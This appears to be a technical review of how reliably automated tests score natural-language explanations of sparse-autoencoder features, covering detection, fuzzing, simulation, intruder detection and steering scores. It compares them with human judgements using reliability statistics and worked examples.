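Detection scores vary heavily with the draw of passages but hardly at all with the wording of the explanation. A new draw also makes the explainer write a new explanation, but this probably affects the scores less than the change of passages does, because detection still had an ICC of 0.75 or more when the two explainers wrote their explanations from identical passages.

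Much of the remaining disagreement between rankings comes from how short the test is. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so one answer changes the score by 0.05. The standard deviation of the features' scores within each draw was also about 0.05. A typical feature was therefore about one answer away from the average, and a ranking based on such small differences can't be stable.

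The researchers also checked whether the same features stayed in the top ten. They divided the number of features that appear in both top tens by the number that appear in either, then compared the result with chance. For detection on Pythia, the overlap works out to about nine shared features after rewording, about one after a change of explainer, and fewer than one after a new draw. The low overlap between explainers looks odd given an ICC of 0.75. Ties may be part of the reason, because scores that move in steps of 0.05 leave many features tied at the edge of the top ten.

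The negative ICCs for simulation and purity also reflect shifts in the average score between draws. The average simulation score across all Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, although independent draws for about 240 features should give nearly equal averages. The averages of the five draws also fell in the same order on Apertus, which suggests a systematic cause. One possibility is that all features shared a random seed, which would select the same ranks from each feature's 100 strongest passages.

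Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that the version of the ICC used for the draws is misleading when there are systematic shifts. It counts these shifts as noise, although a shift common to all features leaves the ranking unchanged. Even with a rough correction, based on the published averages and spreads, simulation's ICC rises only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so the rankings were close to unrelated. However, the printed simulation prompt asks for one number per text, while the standard test requires one per token, so these results may not apply to that test.

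### Is fuzzing unreliable?

Van der Ben and colleagues' results for fuzzing are mixed, though they conclude that it is unreliable under every change and that researchers shouldn't rely on it alone. Under a new draw, fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four tests on both models. Under rewording, it had the lowest, although the passages stay the same and a good test's scores should barely change. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini gave a similar result on Pythia (0.33, against 0.87 for detection), so the choice of paraphraser doesn't explain the low ICC.

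A bigger problem is that their fuzzing test barely beat guessing. Its average scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. The median in the main experiments of Paulo and colleagues was 0.76. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few consistent differences between features to measure, and the ICC will be low whatever the researchers change.

The paper describes the test in two ways. In the main text, the scorer judges whether marked tokens represent the feature. In one part of the appendix, the tokens are masked, and the scorer predicts whether the original token would activate the feature. Given "Please don't **stop** the music", the scorer only has to check the marked word in the first version, but has to guess the hidden word in the second. The printed prompt fits the marked version, so the experiments probably used that one.

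Neither version matches the original. The appendix draws all its test items from activating passages, while Paulo and colleagues take their negative items from non-activating ones. In 2024, EleutherAI's scorer failed to reject wrong marks in activating passages, and a similar failure would explain scores this close to chance. The printed prompt also lacks the solved examples that Paulo and colleagues include.

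This conclusion therefore applies to a short and unusually hard version of fuzzing. In the original experiments, fuzzing scores correlated at 0.75 with simulation scores, which would be unlikely if the fuzzing scores were mostly noise. That correlation doesn't show how stable the original test is under rewording, and the low figures here are a good reason to check.

Detection also differed slightly from the standard version. According to the appendix, its positive items were the ten strongest passages, the same ones the explainer normally read, although the paper elsewhere calls the test passages held-out.

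### Noise or a real difference between corpora

A feature's score can change between corpora for good reasons. One Pythia feature was explained as bacterial species and infection on the Pile, and as computer viruses on GitHub code. Both explanations could be right if the feature responds to a broad idea of viruses and each corpus shows only part of it.

Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but argue it can't explain instability between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text. Under simulation scoring, the top tens from those two corpora overlapped less than chance would predict.

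If features really behaved differently across corpora, changing the corpus should lower the ICC more than drawing new passages from the same corpus. This happened for fuzzing on both models but not for detection, where the ICC was 0.15 across corpora and 0.18 across draws on Pythia, and 0.41 and 0.07 on Apertus. The comparison is rough, because the corpus experiment used each feature's ten strongest passages and the draw experiment picked ten at random from the strongest 100. Drawing twice from each corpus would settle the question, because any difference between corpora beyond the noise between draws from the same corpus would be real.

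Averages are much steadier than individual scores. Mean detection on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four corpora. Paulo and colleagues likewise found a median detection score of 0.74 with their usual web text and 0.76 with the Pile. Comparisons between autoencoders average over many features, so they can be repeatable even if feature rankings are not.

Van der Ben and colleagues are more pessimistic about such comparisons. In their analysis, the four pipeline choices accounted for far more variance than the autoencoder's design, which contributed 3% or less in seven of eight cases. The exception was detection on Apertus, where the paper gives 11% in the text and 15% in a table. But design's small share may only mean that the three designs were about equally interpretable. Researchers can also remove much of the pipeline's influence by using the same corpus, explainer and sampling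 method for every autoencoder they compare, so the warning applies mainly to comparing scores from different papers.

### Choosing between two explanations of one feature

Chen's comparison of rival explanations was a harder test of repeatability. The scorer, Jev, used simulation to rate the explanations on two sets of passages: the 25 per feature that Neuronpedia had stored, and about ten per feature taken from web text.

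For 25% to 31% of features, the highest-scoring explanation differed between two halves of the same set. Random choices would have differed for about 52%, so the scores carried some information about which explanation was better, but not much.

The same data ranked the features themselves quite well, and Chen's split-half estimates put the upper limit on the ranking's repeatability at 0.93 and 0.89. Ten passages can show that one feature is easier to explain than another, but they can't reliably show which of two similar explanations is better.

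Randomness in the scorer contributed a negligible part of that noise, far less than the choice of passages. When Jev scored the same inputs again, fewer than 10% of its token-level predictions were identical, but the old and new predictions correlated at 0.995 or higher. Chen's test covers only simulation with one scorer and one autoencoder. It also split the passages in half, so scores from the full sets would be somewhat more reliable.

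### A different scorer

Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same explanations. The table gives the median, with the middle half of the scores in brackets.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |

Both medians are higher with the large Llama than with the small one, but Claude doesn't raise them further. Claude's detection scores are more spread out, though. If the extra spread reflects real differences between explanations, Claude would rank them more reliably despite its lower median.

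The row for the small Llama needs some caution because the paper reports exactly the same medians and ranges for it in a separate comparison of explainers, where that model wrote the explanations. Both rows may come from one run, or one may be a copying error.

Other data confirm that the choice of scorer affects the level of the scores. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs on Chen's sample of 500 GPT-2 features, the average score was 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the scorer and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. Those items contain structural cues, so the gap may differ elsewhere, but it is as large as many reported differences between explainers.

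A change in the overall level of scores wouldn't matter if every scorer produced the same ranking. In *C²R* (2026), a study of a new way to train autoencoders, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 both scored 128 features from each autoencoder, using 15 test passages per feature. The correlation between their scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two models would rank 11% to 20% of pairs of features in opposite orders. Two models from the same family probably agree more than unrelated ones would.

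### How many passages are enough?

For detection, a rough answer follows from the way balanced accuracy is calculated. If a scorer accepts a share R of activating passages and rejects a share S of the others, and there are n passages of each kind, the variance due to the choice of passages is

[R(1 − R) + S(1 − S)] / 4n

If R = 0.6 and S = 0.9, the score is 0.75, which is fairly typical. With 100 passages of each kind, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.03. Half of the detection scores in Paulo and colleagues' main experiments fell between 0.63 and 0.85, which implies a total standard deviation of about 0.16, so nearly all of the variation must be real differences between features. The table extends the calculation to shorter tests, assuming normally distributed scores. Its last column estimates how many pairs of features would change order in a repeat of the test on new passages.

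| Passages of each kind | Noise in a score | Reliability | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 23% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 8% |

By this estimate, 30 passages of each kind are enough for a fairly stable ranking of features. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 of each. The 15 passages in *C²R* and the 14 in SAEBench are too few to rank individual features reliably.

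The table's figures are optimistic because they leave out the effects of a new explanation or a new scorer. They also depend on features differing as much as they did for Paulo and colleagues. With ten passages of each kind, van der Ben and colleagues measured 0.18 and 0.07 under new draws, compared with 0.76 in the table, probably in large part because their scores varied little. Researchers can check their own data by scoring a sample of features on two independent draws, which is close to what van der Ben and colleagues recommend.

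Comparing rival explanations takes a longer test. Detection would need about 110 passages of each kind to put two explanations in the right order 90% of the time if their true scores differ by 0.05, and about 680 if they differ by 0.02. Testing both explanations on the same passages would reduce these numbers because some errors would cancel out, but many features are too rare to supply hundreds of activating passages.

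## Which test agrees best with human judgement?

Of the tests that grade explanations, fuzzing agrees best with human judgement in both of the studies that compare several tests, with a correlation of 0.69 in each. But the people in both studies saw highlighted tokens, as the scorer does in fuzzing, which probably explains part of its lead. There is much less evidence about steering tests, and Paulo and colleagues did not compare their intervention scores with human judgements.

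### What "human judgement" has meant

The most direct way to get human judgements is to show people an explanation next to a passage and have them rate how well it fits. People can also do the scorer's job, as in *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026), where participants wrote explanations and then predicted which new passages would activate each feature.

In other studies, people choose between examples without reading any explanation. Researchers who study image networks have shown people two images and asked them to pick the one that strongly activates a unit. Paulo and Belrose drew on this work when they designed their tests for text. For steering, people read the model's output and judge whether an explanation fits the effect.

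| Study | People | Material | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Number not given | 81 explanations, 700 passages | Rate how well the explanation fits each passage |
| Paulo and Belrose | The authors | 56 features | Find the passage that doesn't belong |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Six graduate students | 100 features, three explanations each | Rate the fit to activating text and to the effect on output |
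| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Three graduate students | 100 features | Pick the steered texts that match the explanation |
| Liu and colleagues | Two researchers | 40 features | Rate explanations of the input, the output and the link between them |
| Jin and colleagues | Three annotators | 30 features | Write an explanation, then predict activation on 15 passages |

These tasks measure different things. Rating an explanation shows whether it looks right to the rater. Predicting the feature's activation shows whether the explanation is useful, because the predictions can be checked against the actual activations. Picking out the odd passage measures how recognisable the feature is, but a recognisable feature can still have a bad explanation.

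### Ratings of 81 explanations

Paulo and colleagues had people rate explanations from 1 to 4. A 1 meant that the explanation was unrelated to the text, a 2 that it was vaguely related, a 3 that it was incomplete but present in the text, and a 4 that it described the activation of the tokens. Each explanation was rated on at least five passages (almost nine on average), and its human score is the average of those ratings.

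The first column of figures below gives each test's Spearman correlation with the human scores. The other two columns are estimates from those correlations. The last column uses the same normality assumption as the earlier estimates of how often two tests rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

| Test | Correlation with people | Rough 95% interval | Pairs that people would order the other way |
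|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 | 25% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 29% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 | 29% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 | 38% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 | 39% |

The intervals come from a standard formula. It first stretches the correlation r onto a scale where the sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The margin of error on this scale is 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of explanations. For fuzzing, z is 0.848 and the margin is 1.96 / √78, or 0.222, so z could be anywhere from 0.626 to 1.070. Converting these limits back gives correlations of 0.56 and 0.79. The formula is for Pearson correlations, and the true intervals for Spearman correlations are slightly wider.

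The intervals for fuzzing and detection overlap a good deal, but that doesn't settle whether one test is better. Both correlations use the same 81 explanations and the same ratings, so an unusual sample would tend to raise or lower both. A paired test accounts for this, but it requires the human, fuzzing and detection scores of each explanation. An analyst would repeatedly draw 81 explanations at random from the 81, allowing repeats, and calculate both correlations for each draw. The share of several thousand draws in which detection has the higher correlation would show how secure fuzzing's lead is.

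A rougher version needs only one extra number, the correlation between the two tests, which was 0.73 among the 800 explanations that Paulo and colleagues scored with every test. If it was similar among these 81 explanations, a standard test for correlations that share a variable gives a p-value of about 0.10 for fuzzing's lead over detection. The p-value for its lead over simulation is about 0.12. So fuzzing is probably ahead, but this study alone doesn't establish it. If the true correlations match the observed ones, a study would need about 230 explanations to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between fuzzing and detection.

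There is stronger evidence that the top three methods (fuzzing, simulation and detection) each beat both surprisal and embedding scoring. The same calculation gives p-values of about 0.03 or less for these comparisons.

Paulo and colleagues don't say how many people gave the ratings or how often they agreed with each other. Noise in the ratings would lower all five correlations by about the same factor, so it is unlikely to have changed the order. But every test could agree with a careful reader better than the table shows.

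### Did the highlighting favour fuzzing?

A rater has to know which tokens were active to decide whether an explanation "describes the activation of the tokens". Of the five tests, only fuzzing gives the scorer the same information. The scale also seems designed for passages that activate the feature, since a passage with no active tokens has no activation to describe.

A rater judging the "stop" feature from earlier might read "Please don't **stop** the music" with the explanation "the word 'stop'". The explanation is too broad, but the rater could reasonably give it a top rating, because it fits the highlighted word and the rater can't know that the feature stays at zero on "She waited at the bus stop". Fuzzing also gives this explanation a perfect score, while detection can give it a lower one if the test includes passages like the one about the bus stop.

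Suppose instead that the explanation is "the words 'don't' and 'won't' when 'stop' comes next". The rater can see that the highlighted word is neither "don't" nor "won't" and will probably give a 2 or a 3. Fuzzing also rejects the explanation, but detection gives it a perfect score. Fuzzing therefore agrees with the rater about both explanations, although they are right only about this one and miss the same fault in the first.

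In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a real feature that could mislead a rater in this way. They train a model to write explanations and reward it according to how strongly text written from each explanation activates the target feature. For this feature, from Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model's explanation was about film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing such titles activated the feature at 12.4, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded. GPT-5's explanation on Neuronpedia was "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". "Hates" is such a verb, so someone who saw it highlighted in a few titles might accept this explanation. But when a language model used the explanation to write a sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, the feature stayed at zero.

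Highlighting can't account for all of fuzzing's agreement with people. Detection reaches 0.59 without highlighting, and simulation does about as well without it, so most of what the raters responded to must be visible in the passage as a whole.

The best evidence that marks matter comes from the later version of Paulo and Belrose's work, where fine-tuning an embedding model on marked passages raised its agreement with people from 0.42 to 0.78. The training may also have taught the model other things, such as which kinds of similarity matter for features. Still, a gain that large suggests that a test agrees much better with people when it uses the information they had.

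A fairer comparison would have some people rate passages with highlighting and others rate the same passages without it. It would also include passages that don't activate the feature, so that people could give lower ratings to explanations that cover too much. If fuzzing still agreed best with the ratings made without highlighting, its lead would not be due only to its layout resembling the one people saw.

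### Finding the odd passage out

Paulo and Belrose consider human evaluation the gold standard for interpretability. They think language models are valid judges only if their judgements correlate strongly with people's. Their test, intruder detection, doesn't use an explanation. It adapts a task that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list.

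Each item has five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at strengths from the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. Marks surround the active tokens in the other four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The intruder has as many marks as the other passages have on average, rounded down. The score is the share of items in which the judge finds the intruder, and guessing would give 20%.

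The authors did the task themselves on 56 features from autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, typically seeing 10 to 20 items per feature. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Paulo and Belrose then compared their own accuracy on each feature with four automated scores, using Pearson correlations. The intervals come from the same formula as before, with n = 56.

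| Score | Correlation with human accuracy | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.66 |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.71 between fuzzing and detection on the same features, which allows a paired comparison. In that comparison, the p-value for fuzzing's lead over detection is about 0.02. Combining this with the p-value of 0.10 from the rating study gives about 0.004, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. But the two studies could share a bias, because both showed people marked tokens.

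Intruder detection involves no explanation, so the 0.84 doesn't make it a better test of explanations. Its score also had an advantage over the others, because Claude did exactly the same task as the people. Paulo and Belrose acknowledge this when they compare their result with the earlier 0.69 for fuzzing, where people and scorers had different tasks.

Agreement with humans also depends on the model used as the judge. Gemini Flash 2.0's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy, nearly as high as Claude's, while QwQ 32B and Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.78 and 0.77. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.64, so a weak judge can give scores that are much too low and still get part of the ranking right.

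Claude mostly found features less interpretable than the authors did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that Claude isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

The human scores should be treated with caution, however, because the judges had designed the test and knew what they hoped to find. People with no stake in the result might do worse. The judges shuffled the items so that those about the same feature seldom came close together, but they could still remember earlier items, whereas the models saw each item in a fresh session.

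The random marks may also have made the intruder easier to find. If the marks fall on "of" and half of a surname in one passage, and on meaningful words in the other four, a person can find the intruder without working out what the feature responds to. Marking the tokens that activate the intruder's own feature would make this harder, because the marks would follow a pattern in all five passages.

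To check how well people agree with each other, the study had two people judge 40 features, with three to five items each. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87. If accuracies varied as much as in the main experiment, two people judging different items would reach only about 0.7, because luck plays a large part in scores based on so few items. The two people probably judged the same items, in which case some of their agreement reflects the difficulty of particular items rather than of the features. Claude's agreement with human judgement also varied by person, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.69.

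Paulo and Belrose also used intruder detection to study how a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. In this version, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it was among the weakest passages and the other four were among the strongest. When the strengths were reversed, the model succeeded about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

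This may be because the strongest passages share an obvious theme, so a weak one stands out among them. Weak passages have less in common, and the model may pick one of them as the intruder because the strong passage looks like the best example of the feature. Using only the strongest passages could therefore make agreement between the model and people look better, since both can easily see the theme.

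### Human ratings of steering

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had six graduate students rate explanations of 100 features from Gemma 2 2B. The students judged how well each explanation described what activates the feature (input faithfulness) and how the feature affects the model's output (output faithfulness). Each feature had three explanations: one based on activating passages, one on the vocabulary tokens its direction points to, and one on all the available evidence.

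The students' average ratings broadly matched the automated results. Explanations from activating passages scored higher on input than those from vocabulary tokens but lower on output, and the combined explanations scored highest on both. A random ranking of the three methods would have had a one in six chance of matching the automated order on each measure.

This agreement is about three methods, averaged over 100 features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report a correlation for individual features, so the result can't show whether their steering test picks out the explanations that people prefer. They also point out that the input ratings may be biased towards the activation-based explanations, because the students compared all the explanations with the same data that the explainer had used to produce the activation-based ones.

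When students did the output test, explanations from vocabulary tokens scored slightly lower than Gur-Arieh and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that people find a feature's effect hard to judge because it can involve subtle changes spread over several texts.

Their second study supports this. Three graduate students did the judge's multiple-choice task on equal numbers of features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini chose correctly more often than the students did.

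Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these answers to test whether GPT-4o mini could replace a human annotator. The procedure leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the other two. The model gets an allowance, here 0.15, because it costs less than a person. It passed against all three students, with a p-value of 0.03. Because of the allowance, this result shows only that the model is an acceptable substitute. The evidence that it is a better judge comes from the correct answers.

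If the model is more accurate than people at this task, human judgement is a poor gold standard. The results of a steering test could then differ from human judgements because people missed something. This is less of a problem when people rate an explanation against a highlighted word, because they can see the evidence.

Liu and colleagues had two researchers with autoencoder experience rate 40 features on five-point scales. Neither saw the automated scores or the other's ratings. For each feature, they rated the explanation of what activates it, the explanation of what it promotes, and the plausibility of the proposed link between the two.

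The paper compares only the last of these with an automated score. A language model also graded each proposed link from 1 to 5, and its grades had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings. The researchers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.87. If a rating of 4 or more counts as a pass, the model agreed with one researcher on 38 of the 40 features and with the other on 37.

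These figures are encouraging for that kind of judgement, but a random sample would probably give lower correlations. Liu and colleagues chose features with low, middle and high grades, and agreement is easier when the grades differ widely. In the full set of 250 features, the agent's final explanations had an average grade of 4.0, so most random pairs would have had similar grades.

The researchers agreed less about what kind of link each feature had. They gave the same label ("same meaning", "connected" or "unconnected") to 70% of the features. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding that 64% of features have connected but different meanings depends on these labels, so it is less certain than it looks.

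Of the automated scores, the steering-based one most needed a check against human judgement. It measures how well an explanation covers the tokens that steering promotes. Liu and colleagues checked it with a second language model but not against people. They could have done so without collecting more ratings, because they already had human ratings of the output explanations for the same 40 features.

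Paulo and colleagues validated their intervention score with random features and shuffled explanations. This shows that the score responds to real differences, but again not that people would rank the explanations in the same way. The steering studies above don't show this either, because they concern other scores.

A simple, direct check would have people read an explanation with a clean and a steered continuation of the same prompt, then choose the continuation with more of the described concept. The share of correct choices for each feature could then be compared with its intervention score. With 80 features and 30 prompts each, this would take 2,400 choices. The steering strength would have to be the same as in the automated test, since stronger steering would make the choice easier without making the explanation better.

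### Matching answers and matching rankings

Jin and colleagues report two measures of agreement between GPT-5-mini and human annotators, which give very different impressions. The model and the annotators gave the same answer 97.3% of the time when predicting whether a passage would activate a feature, but the correlation between their scores for whole features averaged 0.74.

The three annotators came from the researchers' university and had high-school-level English. For each of 30 features, they read 15 activating passages and wrote an explanation of up to 30 words. They then read 15 new passages and listed the ones they expected to activate the feature, so each person made 450 predictions.

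| Agreement with GPT-5-mini | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of feature scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Same answer on a passage | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% |

An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Two scorers each judge 15 passages for four features:

| Feature | Scorer A, correct answers | Scorer B, correct answers | Passages on which they differ |
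|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

They give the same answer on 58 of the 60 passages, or 96.7%. But the correlation between their feature scores is only 0.5, because the features' scores differ so little that two disagreements are enough to change their ranking.

Something similar probably happened in the real study. GPT-5-mini's average score was about 0.92 for both kinds of autoencoder, or roughly one mistake in 15 passages, so most features must have scored within an answer or two of each other. A mismatch rate of 2.7% means about 12 mismatched answers per annotator across 30 features, which is enough to change the ranking of many of them.

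The correlation of 0.74 is also imprecise. With 30 features, its 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87, which includes the correlations for all three annotators. The differences between them may be due to chance.

The figure that matters depends on the use. A researcher comparing the average scores of two autoencoders needs a scorer that is right on the whole, and 97.3% is reassuring for that purpose. Someone looking for the worst explanations in a set needs the ranking to be right. With a correlation of 0.74, the scorer would order about 23% of pairs differently from a person, if the scores are roughly normal.

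The design also doesn't show where the disagreements came from. Each annotator used their own explanation, while GPT-5-mini used one written by a language model. A different answer could mean that the person understood the feature differently or that the two read a passage differently. The study therefore tests explaining and predicting together. To test the scorer alone, people would have to use the scorer's explanations.

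These correlations don't show whether a test can pick which of two explanations of the same feature people would prefer. They compare different features, so they partly reflect how easy each feature is to explain, as do the correlations between tests. The ratings that Gur-Arieh and colleagues collected come closest to showing this, because the students judged three explanations of every feature, but the paper reports only averages for each method.

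A full study of rival explanations using the detection task would require many human answers. By the earlier estimate, separating two explanations whose true scores differ by 0.05 requires about 110 activating and 110 non-activating passages, or 220 answers per explanation and 440 for the pair. Thirty such pairs would require 13,200 answers, compared with 450 from each of Jin and colleagues' annotators. Asking people which of two explanations better fits a set of activating and non-activating passages would require far fewer answers, but it would measure preference instead of usefulness.
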